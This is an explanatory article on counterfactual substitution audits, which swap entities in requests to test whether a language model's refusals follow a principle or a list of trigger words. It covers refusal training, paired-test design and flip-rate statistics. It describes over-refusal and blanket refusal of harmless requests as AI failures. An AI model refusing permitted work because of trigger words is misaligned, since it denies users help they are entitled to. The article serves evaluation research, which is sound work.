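# Counterfactual substitution audits: testing whether a model's refusals follow a principle or a list of triggers

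## What a substitution audit is and what it can show

A counterfactual substitution audit tests what a language model's refusals depend on. The tester replaces one entity in a request (a nationality, a pathogen, a country, a medicine) with a near-equivalent, sends both versions to the model and compares the responses. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, and a partial refusal is a response that helps but omits substance or adds objections. The audit is called counterfactual because it compares what the model did with what it would have done had the request named something else.

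Substitution audits exist because developers usually state refusal policies as principles, but models learn them from a limited set of examples. A policy might say that the model should not demean people for their nationality, while the examples may mention some nationalities often and others never. If the model learned the principle, it should still refuse when the nationality in a request is changed. If it learned a list of words that tend to come before a refusal, it should stop refusing when the request names a nationality missing from the list. A model relying on such a list would produce insults about unlisted groups. It would also refuse harmless questions that mention a listed group, an error researchers call over-refusal.

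### How models learn to refuse

Developers have to train models to refuse. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *XSTest*, a test suite for over-refusal, that an early version of GPT-4 answered even unsafe prompts and that OpenAI had to train later versions to decline them.

The simplest way to do this is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal, collect harmless requests and pair each with an ordinary answer, and then adjust the model's weights so that it gives the paired response a higher probability. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

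L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Raising it pushes the model towards refusing, while lowering it helps preserve helpfulness. No term in the sum represents the reason for a refusal. The model gets only a request and a target response, and has to infer what connects them.

Refusal training can use very few examples. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trains on 80 harmful behaviours and 80 harmless instructions, goes through them three times, and then tests the model on 296 other harmful behaviours. It rotates the same eight short refusals through all 80 harmful cases, whatever the kind of harm. Other recipes include reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) requires refusals in its training data to open by declining and then give at least two sentences of explanation. *Safety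 Pretraining* (2025) introduces reasons earlier, while the model is learning from web text, by rewriting harmful pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and says what is wrong with the request. Explanations put the relevant property into the training text, but they don't guarantee that the model bases its decision on it. A model could refuse because of a particular word and then produce the explanation that usually follows.

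The other main technique is reinforcement learning, where the model writes a response, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Large developers combine the two. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models. In the example stage, a model reads the request together with the written safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. Developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train on the reasoning and answer, so the model has to recall the policy without seeing it. In the reward stage, models up to o3 were rewarded for correctly refusing or complying. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer receives no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can receive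 a high one. A model trained this way may respond to a swap by giving a general answer instead of a detailed one, without refusing, which makes an audit harder to score.

Training on a written policy makes it more plausible that a model has learned something like a principle, because the policy states one. But the policy still affects the weights only through a finite number of particular requests.

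### Three hypotheses about what the examples taught

Suppose a training set contains refusals of insults about ten nationalities, and its harmless examples never mention nationality. At least three rules fit this data: "refuse if the request names one of these ten", "refuse anything about nationality", and "refuse to demean people for where they come from". They agree on every training example, so training alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. Xue and colleagues give a less tidy case, a request for help making a video with fake customer testimonials. The deception makes the request harmful, but fine-tuning also ties the refusal to the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of creating a video.

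This is true of learning in general. How a system handles new cases is "always underdetermined by data" (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021, *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*), so it also depends on the learner's inductive biases. For refusals, it helps to distinguish three hypotheses about those biases.

The *trigger list* hypothesis holds that refusal depends on particular words or entities from training. Röttger and colleagues described something close to this when they attributed over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) set out to measure that sensitivity word by word. The *learned principle* hypothesis holds that refusal depends on the property that makes a request harmful, whichever entity has it. The *graded association*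 hypothesis, which falls between the two, holds that refusal becomes more likely the more a request resembles the training examples, without following a sharp list or a stated property.

| Request | Trigger list | Graded association | Learned principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, names an entity from training | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful, names a near-equivalent absent from training | answers | refuses almost as often | refuses |
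| Harmful, names an unfamiliar member of the same class | answers | refuses less often as resemblance falls | refuses |
| Harmless, but uses the trained word | refuses | refuses sometimes, depending on the rest of the wording | answers |

Substituting a near-equivalent works well for exposing a short list, but it does little to distinguish graded association from a principle, since both predict a refusal. Those two hypotheses make different predictions for the unfamiliar member and the harmless request. The prediction for the unfamiliar member assumes that the model has learned what the entity is, because a model can't apply a principle about dangerous pathogens to a name it has no information about. Different hypotheses can also hold for different topics within the same model, which could have a principle about insults and a list for medicines.

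Psychologists have for decades studied a closely related distinction, between learning a rule and comparing new cases with remembered ones. Dasgupta and colleagues turned it into a test for machines. In their illustration, colour decides an object's label and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees a green diamond called "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both called "fep". It is then shown a green circle. A learner that follows the rule says "dax". One that goes by resemblance has no clear answer, because the object shares its colour with the dax and its shape with a fep. To measure how far a learner relies on resemblance, they calculate how much lower its accuracy is here than when it has seen no circles before the test.

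The same design can test refusals if the harmful act replaces colour and the entity replaces shape. For example, a model's training data might include refused requests for insults about Poles, along with answered harmless questions about both Poles and Latvians. The test is how the model responds to a request for an insult about Latvians. If it generalises by resemblance to its training examples, the harmless questions about Latvians will make it more likely to comply. An entity that is common in harmless training data may therefore be a harder test than one that rarely appears in training.

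The small neural networks in that study fell between the two extremes, with larger ones relying more on resemblance. But *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) found that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, generalised more by rule from what training had stored in their weights, and more by resemblance from examples in the prompt. Refusal training changes the weights, so this result slightly favours the principle. Both results come from artificial categories, though, and neither experiment involved a refusal, so they don't rule out any of the three hypotheses.

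### Why an audit needs two kinds of pair

An *invariance pair* is two requests that differ in one entity and should get the same treatment. A *contrast pair* is two requests that look alike but differ in how harmful they are, so they should get different treatment. One contrast pair from Röttger and colleagues is "kill a Python process" and "kill a person".

The swap itself produces only invariance pairs, and a model can pass all of them by blanket refusal, which means refusing almost everything in a topic whether harmful or not. Its responses would then be consistent across nationalities, pathogens and countries. A model that answers everything would pass too. *XSTest* guards against this by adding 200 unsafe near-twins to its 250 safe prompts, which a model should answer, because a model with no safety training would get full marks on the safe prompts alone.

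For example, a model should decline "Write an insulting stereotype about Poles" but answer "Explain where insulting stereotypes about Poles come from", which is a question about history or sociology. Replacing Poles with Latvians in both requests gives four in total. Suppose that only Poles appeared in the refusal training.

| Model | Insult, Poles | Insult, Latvians | Origins, Poles | Origins, Latvians |
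|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned principle | refuses | refuses | answers | answers |
| Trigger list containing "Poles" | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |
| Graded association | refuses | refuses somewhat less often | refuses sometimes | refuses seldom |
| Blanket refusal | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| No refusal training | answers | answers | answers | answers |

The two insults form an invariance pair, as do the two questions about origins. For each nationality, the insult and the question form a contrast pair. Blanket refusal passes both invariance pairs and fails both contrast pairs, while the trigger list fails all four.

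A model that refuses 95 percent of the time at random, regardless of the request, would treat the two halves of an invariance pair alike in about 90 percent of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), which would look impressively consistent. But its chance of getting all four cells right is only about 0.2 percent (0.95² × 0.05²). A model that refuses at random can't have more than a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, whatever its refusal rate.

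An audit that swaps only the nationality can still miss some lists of triggers. A model that refused whenever a prompt contained the phrase "write an insulting" would produce exactly the same results as one that had learned a principle. Changing the nationality tests only whether the model relies on a list of nationalities. To test for lists of verbs or phrases, the auditor has to vary those too.

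### Where the method comes from

Substitution audits are older than language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving half of them White-sounding names and half African-American-sounding names. Résumés with White names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 percent. They also varied résumé quality, which makes this an early four-cell design. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names. Employers treated the two groups equally for 88 percent of the advertisements, mostly because of blanket refusal, since 83 percent of all advertisements led to no callback for anyone. Among the 220 advertisements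 that produced at least one callback, treatment was equal in 63.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalized the intuition by defining a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The definition doesn't require the decisions to be good, so giving everyone the same answer satisfies it.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, applied substitution to text. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5 percent of all comments, and their classifier treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity. They showed this by inserting identity words into 77,000 template sentences, half toxic and half not. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*,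 trained classifiers to ignore swaps among 35 identity words and tested them on 12 others, an early use of what refusal research would call held-out entities. They also warned that some swaps should change the classification. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "that's so gay" removes the insult.

Both kinds of pair became general tools in 2020. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed invariance tests from software engineering and found that changing a place name in a tweet altered one commercial sentiment model's output in 21 percent of tests. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) had experts make small edits that change the right answer, and counted a model as correct only when it got every item in a set right. *XSTest* then applied the contrast idea to refusals.

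### What a finite test cannot settle

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". They can show that a model draws its boundary in the wrong place, but they cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can label every possible input. Substitution audits have the same limit. If a model refuses insults about Poles, Latvians and Danes, the result rules out any list of triggers that lacks one of the three, but not a list that contains them all. Each further nationality the model refuses to insult rules out more lists, but there is always a longer list that fits the results.

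Random sampling helps estimate what share of nationalities the refusal covers. If a tester draws 60 nationalities at random and the model refuses the insult for all of them, the tester can say with about 95 percent confidence that the model would answer for no more than one nationality in twenty. This result doesn't show whether the model follows a principle, because a thorough list of triggers could produce it just as easily.

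In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a more radical version of the point against the Turing test, in which a machine passes for intelligent if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He argued that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in the processing behind it, so that one is intelligent and the other is not. He also described Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a real program that came close to a pure trigger list. It scanned a sentence for ranked keywords, and any mention of "father" set off one of its replies about fathers. The program did well in short conversations but rarely fooled people for long once they set out to explore what it could do.

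A machine that has only memorised its answers runs into physical limits, however. In a 2015 post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber summarised a calculation that no such machine could get through more than a few seconds of a Turing test, because the universe couldn't store all the possible conversations. This argument only partly supports behavioural tests of refusal. There are about 200 countries, and a model with billions of parameters can easily store 200 names, so an audit that varies only the country will never make a list implausible. If the audit also varies the task over 50 kinds and the wording over 20, there are 200,000 combinations, and a separate entry for each begins to look like a poor explanation. A compact rule that ignores the country explains the same behaviour much more simply, though it may still be the wrong rule.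 Graded association is harder to rule out this way, because a smooth tendency to refuse whatever resembles the training examples needs no list entries.

If a model refuses a request about a held-out entity, one kept out of the fine-tuning data and used only for testing, that is evidence that it isn't just matching a list of trained names. But outsiders seldom know which names a commercial model was trained on, so when it refuses a request about an obscure nationality, that may only mean that the developer's examples included that nationality. If a list did cover every existing member of a class, the difference between a list and a principle would not matter to users in practice until the class gained a new member, such as a newly described virus or a newly founded state.

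## Choosing substitutes that are close enough

Replacing Poles with Latvians in a request for an insulting stereotype changes one word, and the two groups are probably close enough. Many swaps are harder to judge. Two painkillers can differ in how dangerous an overdose is, and two countries can have opposite laws on the same act, so a model may be right to treat them differently. Before testing any model, the auditor needs good reasons to think that both versions of a prompt deserve the same response.

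### Building a pair

The auditor begins with a seed request, the original wording that the other versions are adapted from, and names the property that should decide the response. For "Write an insulting stereotype about Poles", the property might be that the text would demean people for where they come from. How the auditor words this property determines which substitutes qualify. If the auditor had written "demeans a group with a history of persecution", Latvians would still qualify but the Swiss probably wouldn't.

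The next step is to list the entity's other attributes. These often include legal status, since a medicine sold over the counter in one country may need a prescription in another, and real danger, since pathogens in the same family can differ widely in how often they kill. Fame matters because a model's training data covers some entities far more than others. The list should also cover tone, since a drug's street name suggests a different kind of user from the name a pharmacist would use, and any other meanings a word has. Garg and colleagues warn that automatically substituting identity terms with several meanings can produce nonsense, and that some substitutions need more than one edit. For example, changing "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church" also requires changing "church" to "synagogue".

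The auditor then picks a substitute that shares the deciding property and as much else as possible, and writes down the expected response before running anything. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did this on a large scale for emergency triage, where staff rate how urgently a patient needs care. The audit measures urgency ratings rather than refusals, but builds its pairs the same way. Young and Matthews took 9,368 patient descriptions based on hospital records and swapped the patient's gender and first name, leaving the complaint, vital signs and medication unchanged. They left 22 descriptions unpaired because the complaint was specific to one sex, such as a pregnancy or a prostate problem. Before testing any model, they decided to attribute rating changes to chance if they occurred in fewer than 5 percent of pairs. They rewrote one of their four hypotheses after seeing results from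 two models, and reported the change.

Last, experts in the subject should read both versions, without seeing any model's response, and say whether the two deserve the same treatment. This matters most in biology, where few auditors can judge whether two organisms are equally dangerous. If the experts disagree, the auditor can drop the pair or report it separately.

It also helps to check that the person or model being audited detects the swap. Researchers who audit people have often skipped this step. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, reviewed studies that used names to signal race and found that only 17.5 percent had pretested how people perceived the names. The check is easy to run on a language model. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the gender terms in medical descriptions and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87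 percent of cases for a small Llama model and 96 percent for a larger one. They did this to test their statistics, but an auditor can use the same question to check whether a model detects the swap at all.

### A ladder of substitutes

An example from philosophy helps in deciding how far a substitute should be from the original. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, and the question is whether it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* to explain when the coarser description is right. They map each shade to a broader colour (crimson and scarlet to red, cyan and turquoise to blue) and check whether changing the shade always has the effect that the coarser description predicts. In practice an approximate match is enough, meaning that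 the average effect is very close to almost every individual effect.

Let r(e) be the refusal rate when the request names entity e, and let r̄ be the average over the whole class. The model is responding to the class rather than to particular members if |r(e) − r̄| is small for almost every e and the refusal rate changes when the request names something that is outside the class and calls for a different response. A series of substitutes, each further from the entity that training probably covered, supplies several values of e instead of the one that a single substitute supplies.

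Take a harmless question that a model should answer: "How many paracetamol tablets can an adult safely take in a day?"

| Rung | Substitute | What a switch to refusing would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Alias of the same entity | acetaminophen, the American name | the response depends on the word itself |
| Equivalent member of the class | ibuprofen | the model treats one familiar painkiller as a special case |
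| Obscure member | a painkiller on open sale in only a few countries | the response depends on resemblance to familiar cases, or the model doesn't know the medicine |
| Invented member | a made-up name, with the tablet strength and daily limit given in the prompt | the response depends on recognising a name and not on the stated properties |

An alias is the only kind of substitute whose equivalence nobody can dispute, because both names refer to the same substance. If the model refuses a request under one name and answers it under the other, the failure is unusually clear, provided that the two names have the same tone. A pass is only weak evidence that the model follows a principle, because a trigger list could easily include both names. Substituting an equivalent member of the same category is a stronger test, but the auditor has to argue for the equivalence.

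Obscure members of a category help to distinguish a learned principle from graded association. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty for scoring a comment differently when one identity word was swapped for another. For the identity words used in training, the average difference in score on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, but for held-out words it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. An audit of the classifier that used only the training words would have found almost no difference in its scores. A language model, though, may fail on an obscure entity simply because it has learned too little about it.

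No training list can contain an invented member of the category, and the prompt supplies all the relevant facts about it. But a phrase in that description, such as "toxic above this dose", might trigger a refusal whatever name comes before it. The auditor can control for this by including the same description in the version with the real entity.

A harder problem is that inventing the entity can remove the harm. An insulting stereotype about the people of a nonexistent country doesn't demean anyone, so a model that has learned the principle could reasonably write it. Similarly, instructions that apply only to an imaginary dangerous substance may be useless to anyone. Invented entities therefore work best for harmless requests, which the model should help with, and for harmful requests whose answers would also apply to real members of the class.

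### Why a swap is a bundle of changes

Even a one-word swap changes several things at once. Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology for an intervention that combines the factor of interest with other factors. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's gender, but also how common the phrase is and which words the model associates with the rest of the prompt. The auditor knows exactly which words changed but can't determine exactly how the change shifts the prompt's meaning for the model.

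Causal inference has a name for the assumption that would make this harmless. *Treatment variation irrelevance* means that every version of the same treatment has the same effect. If Y(x, k) is the response when a prompt expresses the value x in wording k, the assumption is that

Y(x, k) = Y(x, k′) for any two wordings k and k′.

Changing the nationality to Latvian has a single effect on the refusal rate only if "Latvians", "Latvian people" and "people from Latvia" all produce the same rate. If they don't, an auditor who tried only one wording has measured the effect of that wording.

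Yang and colleagues take three remedies from causal inference. An auditor can specify the change narrowly enough to leave only one version, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. They use a form of the third, comparing each swap with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. An auditor of refusals can also vary the wording, since writing the same swap in ten ways takes little work.

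Wording that looks neutral can still distort a result. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) studies templates that state a person's group outright, the most common way to build pairs in bias research. An earlier version, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), describes the method. The researchers made one set of templates by adding a racial adjective to neutral job descriptions, such as a sentence explaining what a cartoonist does. They then had models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families label the sentiment of each sentence. Most of the models mislabeled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentence said "White" than they did on average for other groups. Taken at face value, this result would suggest that the models were biased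 against White people.

The researchers doubt this. They suspect *markedness*, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from the assumed default. American writing often mentions that a president is Black but seldom that one is White, so the models may have been reacting to the oddness of the phrase "White president". This is still a hypothesis, because the study didn't alter the training text to see whether the effect went away. Much the same pattern did appear when the researchers prompted the models for a label without fine-tuning them, which fits the hypothesis. The distortion may be shrinking. For errors in the negative direction, the widest gap between any two groups averaged 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for the newer Llama-3-8B.

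Refusal audits could have the same problem wherever English speakers usually leave a default unstated. A legal question that specifies "in the United States" may look slightly unusual because many such questions don't name the country. Auditors can check for this by adding a third version that names no group or country. If only the version that states the default gets a different response, the phrasing is a more likely cause than the group or country it names.

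Another way to deal with a bundle of changes is to test each one separately. Young and Matthews did this for two models, because their main swap changed both gender and name. In the gender-only version, a 59-year-old woman called Keisha became a man still called Keisha. In the name-only version, she became Aaliyah, a name from the same gender and racial group. The ratio in the table below is the number of changed pairs in which the female version got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the male version did. In the name-only rows, gender stays fixed, so the ratio shows only whether ratings drifted in one direction.

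| Model | What changed | Pairs with a different rating | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | name only | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | name only | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, replacing one Black woman's name with another changed the rating almost as often as the full swap did, so the 12 percent figure alone is poor evidence of sensitivity to gender. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because they went against women in both conditions that altered gender and were balanced in the one that didn't.

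Gemini's results are harder to interpret. A bias against women appeared only when name and gender changed together, which Young and Matthews take to mean that the two models arrive at similar behaviour by different mechanisms. They may be right, but they ran Gemini's separate swaps through a different hosting service from its main test. All of the conditions on the second service, including one that removed name and gender, produced changes in 18 to 19 percent of cases, and the move between services could account for some of those changes. The gender-only swap has another flaw in both models, because splitting a bundle of attributes can create a combination that is rare in the model's training data, such as a man called Keisha.

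### Categories that resist substitution

Some critics think the problem isn't only one of wording. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that nobody can change a person's race while holding everything else fixed, even in imagination. If history and social practice make up racial categories, then race affects what a person's other characteristics mean, so changing race changes those characteristics too. In one of the article's examples, a man and a woman go to a job interview with the same résumé, wearing identical skirts. The candidates differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on each of them.

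The objection matters in practice because an auditor who wants names that clearly signal race will tend to pick names that also signal class. In New York birth records, about 92 percent of the boys named DaQuan and of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but Gaddis found that only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, against 56.8 percent of the Jabaris'. In his survey of 7,881 people, respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names were typical of less educated mothers, and 59.5 percent of the time when they were typical of more educated ones.

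Stating the person's education doesn't fully solve this. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues told respondents what degree a named person held. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, though an Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably. Bertrand and Mullainathan had reported little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on the résumés in their study. Both findings could be true, since people may form an impression of someone's class without acting on it.

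Some defenders of causal methods reply by redefining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant view in causal inference. Mossé and colleagues instead accept that race can't change by itself. They treat race as a coarse description of many finer facts, as red is of crimson and scarlet, so a change of race always comes with a change in some of those facts. The auditor has to state which of these facts count as part of race, and others can then challenge that choice.

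Refusal audits need only a more modest reply. Garg and colleagues point out that they alter words in a text, not anybody's identity. An auditor can likewise claim only that replacing one name with another in these requests changed the refusal rate by a certain amount. That claim doesn't depend on what race is, and it bears directly on whether the model learned a principle. If a model helps Jake with a cover letter but refuses DaQuan, the auditor may not know whether the cause was race, class or the rarity of the name. But none of the three should have mattered, so the difference is a failure once the auditor has ruled out ordinary sensitivity to rewording.

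The modest claim doesn't establish that the model discriminates against Black people. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can be evidence of discrimination, but holds that they persuade because most people already agree that candidates with those credentials ought to get the same treatment. In a refusal audit, whoever sets the expected response makes that moral judgement. The argument that nothing in the bundle should matter often fails for countries, because changing the country in a legal question changes the law and perhaps the correct response.

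### Pairs that should get different responses

Garg and colleagues call a pair *asymmetric* when the swap changes the right answer. They exclude such pairs from their definition of fair treatment because requiring equal scores can hurt the more vulnerable group. In their experiments, the classifier they trained hardest to ignore identity words missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and 27 of those had an asymmetric counterpart. It caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterpart.

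Finding these pairs automatically is difficult. The researchers reasoned that asymmetry should be rarer among harmless comments, so they tried enforcing equal scores only on those. The average score difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent the identity words as nearly interchangeable. Even harmless comments can be asymmetric, since one about "black power" can become toxic if "black" is changed to "white".

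Leaving asymmetric pairs out of a refusal audit, as Young and Matthews did with pregnancy and prostate complaints, is the simplest course, but it discards useful information. Suppose a user asks how to buy a medicine without a prescription, and the auditor replaces an over-the-counter medicine with one that legally requires a prescription. The auditor can score the two requests as a contrast pair. A model that gives the same help with both fails, because the principle requires different responses. When the right responses differ only in degree, the auditor can specify an order in advance, for example that the answer about the more dangerous medicine should never be the less cautious one.

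Deciding whether two entities are close enough requires a judgement that the measurements can't supply. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that their method detects whether a model is sensitive to a characteristic, not whether it should be. Because any two entities differ in some way, an auditor who sorts the pairs after seeing the responses can use a difference to explain away almost any failure. The auditor therefore has to label the "asymmetric" pairs, and record the reason for each label, before sending the first prompt.

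## Measuring whether the answer changed

After building the pairs and recording the expected responses, the auditor runs the model and compares its decisions before and after each swap. Language models sometimes change their answers when the same request is reworded or sent again. The auditor therefore has to show that the swap changed the model's decisions more, or more consistently, than rewording or resending does.

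### Flips and their direction

Suppose an audit of 200 harmful requests gives these results:

| | Refuses after the swap | Answers after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses before the swap | a = 95 | b = 31 |
| Answers before the swap | c = 9 | d = 65 |

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. The *net shift* is the refusal rate after the swap minus the rate before it. With n pairs in total:

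flip rate = (b + c) / n = 40 / 200 = 20%

net shift = (c − b) / n = −22 / 200 = −11 percentage points

The refusal rate fell from 63 percent to 52 percent. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could easily explain the fall. If the swap had no systematic effect, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how lopsided the flips are:

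χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 22² / 40 = 12.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 12.1 or more about once in 2,000 tries. The 160 pairs that didn't flip have no effect on the statistic. When an audit yields only a few flips, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer.

Now suppose the auditor rewords the 200 original requests without changing their meaning. This is the *paraphrase baseline*, the control for the swap. The model refuses only the original in 17 cases and only the rewording in 15. The flip rate is 16 percent, the net shift is −1 point and McNemar's statistic is 0.125.

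Of the swap's 40 flips, 31 went from refusing to answering, while the rewordings' flips went both ways about equally. The direction of the flips therefore distinguishes the swap from a rewording more clearly than the flip rates do, which were 20 percent and 16 percent. A trigger list that included the original entities but not their substitutes would produce mostly flips towards answering, whereas general sensitivity to wording would do so only if something about the new wording also favoured answering.

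The auditor can also compare the swap and the paraphrase directly by running McNemar's test on the responses to the swapped and paraphrased requests. Both start from the same originals, so the difference between their net shifts is the refusal rate for swapped requests (52 percent) minus the rate for paraphrased ones (62 percent).

The emergency triage audit by Young and Matthews shows that flip rate and net direction can rank models differently. Changing the patient's gender and name altered Nemotron-3-Super's urgency rating in 43.8 percent of pairs, but the changes were almost evenly split, with 0.92 against women for every one against men. The earlier figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 were 12.0 percent and 2.15 to 1. The net shift was therefore about 4.4 percentage points against women for DeepSeek and 1.8 points against men for Nemotron. An auditor who ranked the models by flip rate would have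 called Nemotron more biased.

The net shift has the opposite weakness, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared the test results of compressed language models with those of the originals. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17.17 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 17.17 percent from wrong to right. McNemar's test correctly found no sign of a directional change, although about a third of the results had changed. A refusal audit could miss similar changes if a swap made the model stricter about some entities and laxer about others, so it needs to report both measures and break them down by entity.

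### Changes too small to flip an answer

Suppose a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time after a swap. It still usually refuses, so an audit that compares the most common response sees no flip, even though the chance of getting an answer has tripled. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures such changes by comparing the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the probabilities of each kind of response before and after the swap, and M is the average of the two, then

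JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

The sum runs over the kinds of response k, here refusing and answering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JSD is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The fall from 95 to 85 percent gives a JSD of about 0.021. A fall from 55 to 45 percent gives only 0.007, but it counts as a flip because it crosses 50 percent.

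Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) doesn't record direction, so a swap that raises refusals can score the same as one that lowers them. It also requires probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, an auditor with access to the model's internals can read these from its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). But a refusal is a whole passage of text, and many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate the probability of refusal by sending each request many times and counting the refusals.

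When an effect has an obvious direction, regression can estimate it. Yang and colleagues code a swap as +1 in one direction and −1 in the other, then estimate the average change in the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of giving it to the probability of not giving it). The estimate shows the direction and size of the swap's average effect.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

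In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues tested whether published evidence of bias holds up when compared against the effect of paraphrasing. They began with 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, leaving out those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender terms changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9 percent of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1 percent. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.272, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the swap had no extra effect). For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Without the paraphrases for comparison, an auditor might have concluded that the smaller model was about twice as sensitive to gender, when it was mostly more sensitive to wording.

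The paraphrases have to change about as much text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5 to 60 percent, one model's flip rate on whether patients could manage at home rose from 6 to 14 percent. They therefore had another model rewrite each prompt up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens came within half a percentage point of the swap's.

They then applied this control to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The tests covered four kinds of edit (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertainty, adding colourful language), three treatment questions, five measures and two Llama models, for 120 tests in all. After correction for the number of tests, neither gender edit had a significant effect. Only 5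 tests were significant, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model.

The choice of control affected these results. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with adding one irrelevant sentence, colourful language flipped answers to the home-care question 26 points more often for the smaller model and 10 points more often for the larger. But the colourful versions changed far more text than the added sentence did. Only 43 of the 196 paraphrases meant to change more than a fifth of the tokens came close to their target. The rest changed too little, which may have somewhat exaggerated the effect of colourful language. For the gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases matched.

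This control might hide real bias. To check, Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a nurse. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far too consistently to be chance. But the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer. In the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias was real, but it would have affected very few decisions on this task.

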